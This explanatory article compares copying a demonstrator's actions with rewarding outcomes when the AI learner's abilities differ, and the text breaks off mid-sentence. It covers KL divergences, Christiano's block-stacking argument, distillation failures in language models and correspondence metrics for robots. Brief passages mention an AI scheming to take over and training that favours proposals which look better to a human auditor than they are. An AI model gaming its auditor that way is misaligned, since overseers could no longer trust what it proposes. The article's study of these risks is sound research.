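# Rewarding outcomes or copying actions when an AI and its teacher have different abilities

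## Two ways to learn from a teacher

Many AI systems are trained to do a task by copying examples of a person, or sometimes another AI system, doing it. Researchers call this imitation learning. The AI in training is the *learner*, and the person or system it copies is the *demonstrator*. Imitation learning is more common than the name suggests. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators.

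A person shows a robot how to stack three blocks while cameras and sensors record the demonstration. The robot's designers can then train it to make the same movements as the person. This is *action copying*, which means training the learner to produce the actions the demonstrator would produce in the same situation. Alternatively, the designers can reward the robot whenever three stacked blocks stand on the table at the end. This is an *outcome target*, a reward that depends on the resulting state of the world and not on the actions that led to it.

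If the robot had the person's hands, eyes and reflexes, copying the movements would also reproduce the stack. If its body or senses are different, the same movements may knock the blocks over, and the robot may be able to build the stack with movements no person would make.

### Policies, rewards and copying

The basic vocabulary comes from machine learning, and Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, set it out in full. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses actions; $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$. A *reward* $r_t$ is a number that scores what happens at time $t$, for instance high for a stable grasp and low for an unstable one. *Reinforcement learning* uses repeated trials to find a policy with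 the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t \;\middle|\; \pi\right].$$

An outcome target for the blocks could set every reward to zero except the last, $r_T$, which is 1 if the stack is standing and 0 otherwise.

The simplest form of action copying is *behavioural cloning*. The designers collect pairs of states and actions from the demonstrations, call this dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and treat the job as ordinary supervised learning: given the state, predict the action. Training lowers the loss

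$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right],$$

which is small when the policy gives high probability to the recorded actions. Nothing in this formula refers to the stack. A policy can predict nearly every movement correctly and still drop the last block, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, make the general point that completing a task depends on physical effects, whatever the plausibility of the action sequence.

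Even when designers can write down a reward, demonstrations save the learner an enormous amount of blind exploration, according to Osa and colleagues. A common approach is therefore to copy first and then refine by reinforcement learning, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo, the program that beat a human master at Go. Designers who cannot write down a reward can try to infer one from the demonstrations, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

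### Measuring how close a copy is

A learner with different abilities will copy imperfectly, so its designers need a measure of how imperfect a copy is. The usual one is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. Write $q_i$ for the probability that the demonstrator does $i$ and $p_i$ for the probability that the learner does. There are two versions, and they give different answers:

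$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}, \qquad D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

With the demonstrator as the reference, the left-hand version is the *forward* divergence and the right-hand version the *reverse*.

Suppose a waiter walks round a table on the left on half of trips and on the right on the other half. Here are the two divergences, calculated with natural logarithms, for robots that increasingly favour the left.

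| Robot goes left / right | Forward, $D(q \,\|\, p)$ | Reverse, $D(p \,\|\, q)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 99% / 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 100% / 0% | infinite | 0.69 |

The forward divergence is an average over what the waiter does. Right-hand trips always have half the weight in that average, and their term grows without limit as the robot stops taking them. The reverse divergence is an average over what the robot does, so a route it never takes has zero weight. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training generative models, describes this as collapse onto one option "without penalty". That slightly overstates it, because the robot in the last row still has a reverse divergence of 0.69 from going left twice as often as the waiter, though the divergence can't rise above that.

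If instead the waiter always goes left and the robot splits its trips evenly, the forward divergence is only 0.69 and the reverse is infinite. The forward divergence therefore penalizes a learner most for omitting something the demonstrator does, while the reverse penalizes it most for doing something the demonstrator never does.

Behavioural cloning minimises the forward divergence, because its loss, averaged over the demonstrated states, equals that divergence plus a term that depends only on the demonstrator. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models. Fine-tuning on examples minimises forward divergence, while reinforcement learning with the standard penalty for drifting from a reference model minimises reverse divergence from a target defined jointly by the reward and the reference model.

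The difference matters most when the learner cannot match the demonstrator exactly. Osa and colleagues show that when a simple policy has to fit a demonstrator with two distinct habits, minimising forward divergence averages the two, while minimising reverse divergence settles on one. A robot that can represent only one preferred heading would therefore aim between left and right, at the table, if it minimised forward divergence. If a robot cannot turn right at all, its forward divergence is infinite whatever it does instead, so its designers cannot use that number to choose among the actions it can take.

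### How abilities differ

An agent's *embodiment* is its body, its sensors and the movements it can make. Osa and colleagues note that a motion recorded from a person may be impossible for a humanoid robot, in which case somebody has to adapt it first. Smaller differences, such as the number of fingers, also matter. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that two robots can share the goal "lift the cup" but need different grasps because they have different numbers of fingers. When the demonstration is a video of a person, there may be no actions to copy. According to Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, such video contains no robot commands, and the images do not fully determine the forces that the task needs.

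The demonstrator and the learner may also observe different things. Osa and colleagues describe a person who walks around an obstacle that the robot does not observe. The robot learns the detour but not the reason for it, so it makes the same detour when nothing is in the way. The robot can also have the advantage, since it may record sensor readings more accurately and more often than a person can.

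Speed is a simpler matter, and robotics has measured it well. *VOLT* (2026), a method for speeding up copied policies, starts from the observation that people tend to demonstrate tasks slowly to avoid errors, and the robot learns their slow pace. Playing the whole motion back faster doesn't solve this, because in *VOLT*'s example the robot then spills the water it is carrying. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how fast quicker demonstrators move along a given path, then used its predictions to change the timing of each demonstration without changing its path. Their robot stacked cups in 3.50 seconds, against 6.02 seconds for the default policy, and succeeded just as often, in 29 of 30 trials. A policy they trained only on the fastest quarter of the demonstrations succeeded in 9 of 30. An earlier system,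 *SAIL* (2025), reached up to 3.2 times the demonstrated speed on real robots. Human pace can also be too fast for a robot, so Moon and colleagues had to add a controller that treats the predicted pace as an upper limit and slows the arm wherever its motors cannot keep up.

Differences in knowledge are harder to spot. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a demonstrator who knows some fact $z$ that the learner does not. The best copy that the learner can produce is a blend over the possible values of $z$,

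$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_z P(z \mid s)\, q(a \mid s, z),$$

where $q(a \mid s, z)$ is what the demonstrator does when $z$ is the case. Drawing an action from this blend is the same as guessing $z$ and then acting as confidently as somebody who had looked it up. The learner also asks questions only as often as the demonstrator did, which is too seldom for a learner that knows less. A learner that knows more has the opposite trouble: it gathers information it does not need and then ignores it. Skill can have the same effect with no hidden fact involved, because a model that is worse than its teacher at mental arithmetic will copy the teacher's habits and reach for the calculator too rarely.

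Because of these differences, the learner may be weaker than its demonstrator, stronger, or better at some things and worse at others. Small language models that learn from large ones, for example, are weaker than their demonstrators. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from the long worked reasoning of larger models, and did better with shorter and simpler examples. The size of this effect in practice is less clear. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that the effect exists but notes that earlier work had not examined it under realistic conditions of use. The cup-stacking robot is stronger than its demonstrator, at least in speed, so exact copying only slows it down.

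Mixed abilities are probably the usual case, and they make copying hardest to interpret. Christiano gives an example in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. A person playing a video game sometimes collects a star. The learner can't collect stars, but it can score just as many points in other ways. Training rewards the learner when a classifier, a program that sorts examples into types, labels its play as human. The classifier may learn to label any player who collects a star as human. The learner would then keep trying to collect stars, fail, and score very few points. Christiano's main argument against copying, in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, also rests on a learner with mixed abilities, a robot that stacks blocks more slowly than a person but fails just as convincingly.

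### Copying steps and judging steps

Designers have options between exact copying and rewarding only results. Ought, the organisation that built the research assistant Elicit, places machine learning systems on a scale from *outcome-based supervision*, which gives feedback only on the final result, to *process-based supervision*, which gives feedback on the steps, judged on their own merits rather than by the outcome. Ought favours the process end, largely because nobody can game an outcome measure that training does not use, but it expects most systems to fall in between.

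In its example of a question-answering system, an outcome-based version trains one network to turn questions into answers. A process-based version trains separate networks to write search queries, pick out relevant passages and summarise them, each on human demonstrations or feedback. An intermediate version keeps the separate steps but lets the system learn whatever search queries lead to highly rated answers.

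Action copying sits towards the process end because the training signal concerns what the demonstrator did at each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models to solve school mathematics problems line by line, and they count two different methods as process-based. In the first, the model learned to copy worked solutions that people wrote. In the second, people read the model's own solutions and marked the first line with a major mistake, if there was one. A second model, called a *reward model*, learned to predict these marks, and the researchers used its scores to choose among new solutions and to train the first model further. They group the two methods together because each needs people who understand the steps.

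Copying requires a demonstrator who can perform the step and a learner who can perform it in the same way, while judging requires only someone who can recognise a good step. A judge can approve a line of working that appears in no human solution, or a slow two-fingered grip on a block that no human would use. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* describes a process that humans have approved, and no human need have carried out that process.

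*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, another Alignment Forum essay, takes this further with a scheme in which an AI thinks for a while, cut off from the outside world, and then proposes a step, such as sending a certain email. A human auditor sometimes rates how reasonable the step looks before anyone carries it out, and that rating is the only training signal. The AI may think for hours in a way that no person could follow, let alone demonstrate. A drawback described in the essay is that training also favours proposals that look better to the auditor than they are.

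The two ends of the scale differ in whether the label records the quality of the step or the result that followed. Short definitions often suggest instead that they differ in the timing of feedback. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), for example, describes outcome-based reward models as scoring a completed text and process-based ones as scoring the steps along the way. But Uesato and colleagues built an outcome-based reward model that scores every line. They labelled each line by whether the whole solution ended in the right answer, so a line with a mistake counted as correct if the final answer was right.

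To teach the robot to stack blocks, the designers can train it to copy the person's movements, have someone approve or reject each of its own movements, or reward the finished stack. Copying requires movements that the robot can reproduce, approval requires a judge who can tell a good movement from one that only looks good, and rewarding the stack requires a description of the result that includes everything the person cares about. Any of these may be missing, so the right choice depends on the task and on how the robot's abilities differ from the person's.

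## Why copying actions can produce the wrong behaviour

A robot that did only what its user would do in its place would rule out most catastrophes, such as an AI scheming to take over the world, unless the user was planning one. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, Christiano calls this the main safety advantage of copying, but argues that a learner can't provide it if its abilities differ from the demonstrator's.

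He first answers some easier objections. It may be unclear what a person would do "in the AI's situation", so he imagines the person operating the AI by remote control, producing outputs in the same format as the AI's. People are often bad at controlling robots, so he would let the person use another AI for the basic motions and train the learner to copy their combined behaviour. Predicting a person may also seem a roundabout way to solve that person's problems, but the predictor can use ordinary planning algorithms to work out what the person would plan. These answers don't settle what a learner should do when it can't match the demonstrator at all.

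### A robot that can only stack slowly

In Christiano's example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds in 95% of trials. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to build the stack, but it can fail in nearly the same way as the person. The user wants the robot to build the stack successfully, even if it does so slowly. Christiano claims that under many natural definitions of the best copy, the robot that best copies the person fails every time.

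To check this, suppose the robot stacks slowly with probability $p$ and lets the pile collapse otherwise.

| | Fast stack | Slow stack | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Robot | 0 | $p$ | $1-p$ |

The reverse divergence, which averages over what the robot does, contains the term $p \ln(p/0)$, so it is infinite unless $p = 0$. Only a robot that always fails gets a finite score, which is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The forward divergence contains $0.95 \ln(0.95/0)$, so it is infinite for every robot.

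Two other common measures stay finite. Write $P$ for the person's distribution, $R$ for the robot's and $M$ for the average of the two. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(R \,\|\, M),$$

which measures how much a single trial tells a judge, on average, about whether the robot or the person performed it. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows of the table above.

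| Measure | Always fails ($p=0$) | Stacks in 95% of trials | Always stacks ($p=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse divergence | 3.0 | infinite | infinite |
| Forward divergence | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.593 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Total variation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Chance that both do the same thing in separate trials | 5% | 0.25% | 0 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence rises with $p$ at the rate $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1.05-p}{1-p}$, which is always positive, so by this measure the robot becomes a worse copy the more often it stacks slowly. Total variation equals 0.95 for every $p$ up to 0.95, so by that measure a robot that always fails only ties for best. Christiano's claim holds for most of the measures here, but not all.

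Now suppose the designers record only whether the blocks ended up stacked or collapsed. All four measures then fall to zero at $p = 0.95$, so the best copy is a robot that stacks slowly and fails as often as the person does. A reward for success would push $p$ to 1, but the forward divergence would then be infinite even when only results are recorded, because the robot's blocks never collapse and the person's do in 5% of trials. Matching the person's results therefore fixes the problem with speed but keeps the person's mistakes.

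Christiano's response is to fall back on maximisation. The designers could maximise the outcome, for example with inverse reinforcement learning, or maximise a rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He thought this was the only response anyone really understood at the time. But maximisation has its own risks, so he still thought it worth trying to repair direct copying, and *Mimicry and meeting halfway* is one of his attempts.

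### How far the argument reaches

Michael Cohen, who has argued for building AI systems that imitate people, replied that a good enough predictor of human actions should do what we want. Such a predictor minimises the forward divergence. It might fail as the robot does if it has too little data, but Cohen thought it would learn everything a person can do that is within its own abilities. He also thought that people who object that we really want the robot to solve the task are wishing for a safe and more capable kind of AI. He agreed that such an AI will be better than imitation if somebody can build it.

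Minimising the forward divergence still favours failing over stacking slowly. Suppose the robot can stack fast in at most 1% of trials, which makes the divergence finite. The divergence is lowest, at 4.18 nats, when the robot stacks fast in 1% of trials and fails in the other 99%. If it instead stacks slowly in 94% of trials and fails in only 5%, the divergence rises to 4.33 nats. Slow stacks don't reduce the divergence because the person never makes one.

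Cohen's reply works much better if the person demonstrates by remote control. A person operating this robot would also have to stack slowly, so the robot would have slow stacks to copy. The remaining difficulty is learning. The model may be too small, have too little data, or get stuck in training, and designers can work on all of these problems.

Christiano has since explained that he aimed the argument mostly at a more ambitious plan, in which the learner copies a person who has AI assistants. Once the designers have trained a learner, they give the person copies of it as the new assistants, then train another learner to copy the improved team. The gap in ability is part of this design because the demonstrator is a person plus many copies of the learner, which a learner of fixed size will sooner or later be unable to match. Cohen's reply is a reasonable defence of copying unaided people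 with a large enough model, but it doesn't cover this plan. Cohen is right, however, that the example doesn't show maximisation to be safe.

Another way out is to choose a measure that takes account of how far apart two results are. The *Wasserstein distance* is the least amount of probability, multiplied by the distance it has to travel, that turns one distribution into the other. Let a collapse be at distance 1 from either kind of stack, and let a slow stack be at distance $c$ from a fast one. For $p$ up to 0.95 the Wasserstein distance between robot and person is

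$$0.95 - (1-c)\,p.$$

If $c$ is less than 1, the best robot stacks in 95% of trials. If $c$ is 1, the result is a tie, as with total variation, and if $c$ is greater than 1, the best robot always fails. So this works only if someone has already decided that a slow stack is more like a fast stack than a collapse is. That decision is easy for blocks but much harder for tasks such as writing answers to questions.

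### A language model that could not stop

Something very like the block example has happened in the training of language models, with a method called *on-policy distillation*. In ordinary distillation, a learner trains on text that a stronger model, the teacher, has written. When the learner then writes on its own, an early mistake can take it somewhere the training text never went. On-policy distillation, the subject of *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), corrects the learner on its own attempts. The learner writes an answer, and at each token (a word or piece of a word) the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each possible next token. Training lowers the reverse divergence between the two models, summed over the answer:

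$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\sum_t D\big(p(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

Here $p$ is the learner, $q$ is the teacher, $y$ is the learner's answer and $s_t$ is the question plus what the learner has written so far. The method is now common. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use it.

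Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher from the same family. The two models used different markers to end an answer. The learner's own marker would have worked, but the teacher never used it, so training suppressed it. The learner almost never produced the teacher's marker, and because the method usually corrects only the tokens the learner writes, it had almost no chance to learn that marker. After 200 training steps, 95% of the learner's answers ran to the length limit.

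When the learner uses its own marker, it gets the right result by an action that the demonstrator never takes, as with the slow stack. The same fix worked here: when the training program treated the two markers as equivalent, only 25% of answers hit the limit, and the average length of test answers fell from 7,234 tokens to 3,939. Ignoring the training signal wherever the learner ended an answer worked equally well.

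The learner's closeness to the teacher did not reveal the failure. In the failed run, the tokens that both models ranked among their top 16 still held 98.8% of the teacher's probability. The learner had drifted into repetitive text, and when Zhang and colleagues had the teacher continue that text, the teacher became more likely to repeat itself too.

Most mismatches do not cause this much harm. The researchers also penalised the learner for using each of five ordinary tokens, including "The" and "So". In each case, the learner stopped using the token and its accuracy fell slightly. They conclude that the serious failure occurs only when the teacher puts almost all its probability on something the learner can't produce but needs for the answer. Fast stacking meets both conditions. Unlike the robot, the language model could in principle learn the missing action, so the researchers switched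 to the forward divergence wherever the learner gave too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens. This raised average accuracy on mathematics by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points over the standard method, depending on the learner's size and starting point.

A learner can also copy successfully and get worse. Li, Zuo and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it to copy its earlier version, and it lost everything it had gained. When they replaced the teacher with a 7-billion-parameter model that scored slightly higher than the learner, the learner fell to about the same level. Their explanation is that the two teachers came from the same training process and had nearly identical habits, which the learner picked up regardless of how well the teacher scored. In another test, a learner gained nothing from copying the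 same 7-billion-parameter teacher, while copying a slightly weaker teacher closed more than 80% of the gap between learner and teacher.

Long answers are also difficult because the teacher has to give feedback on text it would never have written. Li, Zuo and colleagues let a teacher take over the learner's answers partway through. Taking over after 1,000 tokens raised accuracy by 37 percentage points, but taking over after 16,000 raised it by only 2. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports a related problem across several models and tasks, in which training stalls while the learner is still far from matching its teacher.

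### Small models and long solutions

A similar problem occurs in ordinary distillation. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. One comparison used two teachers of the same size, one of which wrote long solutions with a lot of reflection and the other short ones. The other comparison used a 72-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for some of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models.

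| Learner's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The effect of solution length is fairly clear, and it reverses somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The effect of the teacher's size is weaker, since the large teacher was already slightly ahead for 3-billion-parameter learners. Training on one long solution for every four short ones worked better than training on either kind alone, and brought the 3-billion-parameter model's score to 45.9.

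These scores don't show how well the learners did before training. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* added the missing scores, using the same data and code, and found that distillation had made the learners worse in most cases. The original comparison therefore largely showed how much worse they got. It also used only the problems that both teachers solved, which left out the stronger teacher's extra correct solutions.

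The follow-up then tested 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far better than the learners, and trained the learners on every problem their teacher had solved. Distillation now usually helped. On the tasks where it helped, the smallest learners did better with the smaller teacher in eight of eleven, but better with short solutions in only two of ten. When one teacher was much better than the other, its learners did at least as well as the other's. Most of these results come from single training runs on small test sets, so the counts are rough. Still, they suggest that a small learner usually gains more from a much better teacher than it loses by failing to imitate it fully.

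Later papers mostly accept that the teacher should suit the learner. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites findings that training on even a little long-form data can sharply degrade small models, and that learners do best with teachers blended from a model that reasons at length and one that doesn't. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) suggests that the mismatch arises because developers train strong reasoning models to solve problems, and nothing in that training makes their solutions easy to learn from.

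### Demonstrators who see more than the learner

Copying can also fail when the learner is able to perform every action, if the demonstrator chooses between actions by looking at something the learner can't see. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, illustrate this with a row of $N$ doors. The first door has a reward of 1 behind it but needs a long code, which the learner could discover only by trial and error. One of the other doors has a reward of 2 behind it, and the rest have a penalty of 2. The demonstrator knows which door is the good one and always opens it. The learner sees only that the demonstrator never bothers with the code, so it opens one of the other doors at random. Its average reward is

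$$-\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1},$$

which is negative whenever there are more than three doors. Entering the code would have earned it 1.

They call the difference between the demonstrator's policy and the learner's best copy the *imitation gap*. They also prove that the best copy averages the demonstrator's actions over everything the learner can't observe, which is the blend described earlier. In a second example, the learner has to find a goal at one end of a corridor. A sensible agent would walk to one end and turn back if the goal wasn't there. But the demonstrator always knew which way to go, so the copy steps left or right at random until it gets close enough to an end to see it.

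Weihs and colleagues propose combining copying with rewards. They train a second output of the learner's network only to predict the demonstrator's action from what the learner can see. The learner mostly copies where this prediction is good and mostly relies on reward where it is poor. On the doors task, the method reached the best possible average reward of 1, against −0.59 for copying alone and 0 for reinforcement learning alone. When navigating to a given point in realistic simulated homes, it succeeded in 88% of attempts, against 77% for copying and 79% for reinforcement learning. On the harder task of finding a type of object, its 30% success rate was more than double that of copying but slightly below the 32% for reinforcement learning.

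A fact hidden from the learner can cause a further error if the learner keeps a record of its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who has been told where the prize is and always opens that box. The model isn't told, so when it acts on its own it has to pick at random. But in its training data the chosen box always held the prize, so after picking a box, the model predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, when the true probability is still one half.

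The mistake is to treat its own choice as evidence, as though an expert had made it. The correct calculation treats the choice as an *intervention*, something that the model did without knowing where the prize was:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{choice}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{choice})) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A model that reasons in the second way still learns from what it finds in the box. Over repeated attempts it should approach the expert's behaviour under broad conditions, though Ortega and colleagues warn that calculating this correctly requires knowing what causes what. The problem disappears if the learner's observations reveal the hidden fact. Reasoning in the second way would not help much with the doors, where the learner gets only one choice and needs to see that entering the code is the better option.

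Robotics researchers are still working on the imitation gap. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls a demonstrator of this kind "inimitable". *RAIL* (2026) addresses the gap by training the demonstrator, itself an AI, to act only on information that the learner can also recover from its own sensors. The paper reports a smaller gap and faster learning than reinforcement learning from camera images. The method requires retraining the demonstrator, so it cannot be used when the demonstrator is a person.

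The same gap appears in language models that act as their own teachers. In this variant of on-policy distillation, the teacher is a copy of the learner that has also seen the solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on failed attempts. A copy with the solution rescued 77% of them, compared with 37% for a copy without it. The learner can't simply copy this advantage. The paper proves that, under the forward divergence, the part of the loss that training can't remove equals the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden solution, which measures how much one reveals about the other. For the two boxes, that is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, the divergence between an expert who always opens the right box and a learner who guesses.

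*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this method, describes an experiment in which such teachers made models that reason at length up to 17% worse in relative terms, but the same information helped models trained simply to follow instructions. The review observes that a teacher that has the answer stops hesitating. A learner that copies its confidence may skip checks it still needs. According to *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026), these teachers also favour steps the learner would be very unlikely to take at that point, which rewards shortcuts to the known answer over reasoning the learner could use.

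### Facts that the learner does not know

Researchers had long suspected that training a language model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to *hallucinate*, or state false things as if they were true. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled test of this on Google's PaLM 2.

The researchers first asked the model each factual question many times, with varied prompts and some randomness, and labelled a fact "unknown" if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others. If the researchers stopped training when performance on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50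 passes, the model had learned all the unknown facts but had become worse at answering other questions.

The damage reached things that the model had known well. After early stopping, a model that had trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the questions that the original model had reliably got right. After 50 passes it answered 55.8%. Across all the training sets, a simple formula fitted the results closely:

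$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where accuracy is a percentage, and $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model had learned.

This is good evidence that training on unknown facts causes errors, but it doesn't establish that the model learned a general habit of making things up, because some of the lost accuracy could be ordinary forgetting. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a later finding that helps explain the errors. After a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to give the new answer even where it is irrelevant. Gekhman and colleagues found that designers could avoid most of the harm by stopping training early or by removing the unknown facts from the training set, and that removing them did not reduce accuracy.

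## Deciding which effects the learner should reproduce

A robot that has to reproduce a person's result needs a rule for comparing its own result with the person's. This rule, the *effect description*, lists the features of the world that count. For a stack of blocks, it could list the blocks' order, location and orientation, or only that three blocks are standing. The designers of the robot that stacks slowly chose an effect description when they recorded only "stacked" or "collapsed", and under that description the robot was a good copy of the person.

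### The correspondence problem

In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe a learner that watches a demonstrator move through a series of subgoals, which may be states, actions, effects or a mixture of these. The *correspondence problem* is to find actions that the learner can perform with its own body and that lead it from a corresponding starting point through corresponding subgoals.

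Even between people, it can be unclear what counts as copying an action. When a woman raises her left arm, a person facing her can raise the left arm too, or raise the right one to make a mirror image. If she unwraps a chocolate without tearing the paper, a person who tears it off has copied the unwrapping but hasn't kept the paper intact. The match is even looser between species. Dolphins that imitate human trainers use their tails where the trainers use their legs. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn conclude that whether two behaviours match depends heavily on who is judging.

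Their formal version splits the demonstration into $k$ stretches. The demonstrator passes through states $y_0, y_1, \dots, y_k$, and $b_i$ is the sequence of actions that leads to $y_i$. The learner passes through $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_k$ by means of its own sequences $a_i$. A correspondence is a list of matching states and a list of matching action sequences, with the condition that matching actions, begun in matching states, end in matching states. It pairs whole sequences because the learner may need several actions where the demonstrator needs one. The learner then tries to minimise

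$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big((y_i, b_i),\,(x_i, a_i)\big),$$

where $d$ is an error measure that somebody has to choose.

Different choices of $d$ give the two ways of learning from a teacher. If $d$ ignores the states, the learner copies only actions. If $d$ ignores the actions, the learner copies only results, and minimising the sum is the same as maximising an outcome target with a reward of $-d$ at each subgoal. Researchers who study animals call copying results *emulation* and usually keep the word *imitation* for cases in which the learner also reproduces how the demonstrator acted.

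### Matching postures and movements

Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2007), in *Correspondence Mapping Induced State and Action Metrics for Robotic Imitation*, give formulas for $d$ that designers can apply to robots. They describe a posture by a vector $S$ of joint angles, and an action by the change from one posture to the next, $A = S' - S$. For a demonstrator $D$ and a learner $L$ with the same joints, the simplest measures add up the differences:

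$$\mu_{\text{state}} = \sum_j \left|S^D_j - S^L_j\right|, \qquad \mu_{\text{action}} = \sum_j \left|A^D_j - A^L_j\right|.$$

Suppose a person raises an arm from 0° to 30°, and the robot's arm starts at −20°. The state metric is lowest if the robot raises its arm by 50°, and the action metric is lowest if it raises its arm by 30°.

When the joints differ, the researchers first convert the person's vector to the robot's joints by multiplying it by a *correspondence matrix*. Each entry $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the person's joint $i$ in the target for the robot's joint $j$. For example, one angle for the person's left arm sets three angles in the robot's arm, with weights of 1 for the shoulder, 0.5 for the elbow and 0.25 for the wrist, so a lift of 40° becomes 40°, 20° and 10°. A weight of −1 reverses a movement. For a robot dog, the researchers matched the person's arms and legs to the dog's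 four legs, then tried a different matrix in which the right arm moved the dog's head and the left arm moved its tail. They chose all these matrices by hand. They warn that when the bodies are dissimilar, the mismatch will generally not reach zero, so the robot can only aim for the lowest value it can reach.

Even a mismatch of zero doesn't guarantee that the robot will affect the objects on the table as the person did. If every segment of the robot's arm is twice as long as the person's, and every joint is at the same angle, the robot's hand is twice as far from its shoulder as the person's hand is from theirs. It would reach past the box the person was pushing.

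### Matching what happens to the objects

Effect metrics leave the body out and compare the objects. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, in *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, built a system called JABBERWOCKY that records how a person moves and turns blocks on a flat surface, then works out what a simulated robot should do with its own blocks. Let the demonstrator's object move from position $x_D$ to $x'_D$ and turn from angle $\theta_D$ to $\theta'_D$, and let the learner's object start at $x_L$ and $\theta_L$. Each metric is lowest at a different end state:

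| Metric | The learner's object should end at |
|---|---|
| Relative displacement | $x'_L = x_L + (x'_D - x_D)$ |
| Absolute position | $x'_L = x'_D$ |
| Rotation (relative) | $\theta'_L = \theta_L + (\theta'_D - \theta_D)$ |
| Orientation (absolute) | $\theta'_L = \theta'_D$ |

Suppose a person pushes a box 30 cm to the right across a table and turns it 90°. The box starts 20 cm from the left edge at an angle of 0°, so it ends at 50 cm and 90°. The robot's box starts at 60 cm and 45°.

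| Metric | End state | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Relative displacement | 90 cm | pushes the box 30 cm right |
| Absolute position | 50 cm | pushes the box 10 cm left |
| Rotation | 135° | turns it by 90° |
| Orientation | 90° | turns it by 45° |

A designer who asks for "the same effect" could therefore mean any of four results, and in two of them the robot pushes the box in the opposite direction to the person. The conflict doesn't depend on the length of the push. The two target positions differ by

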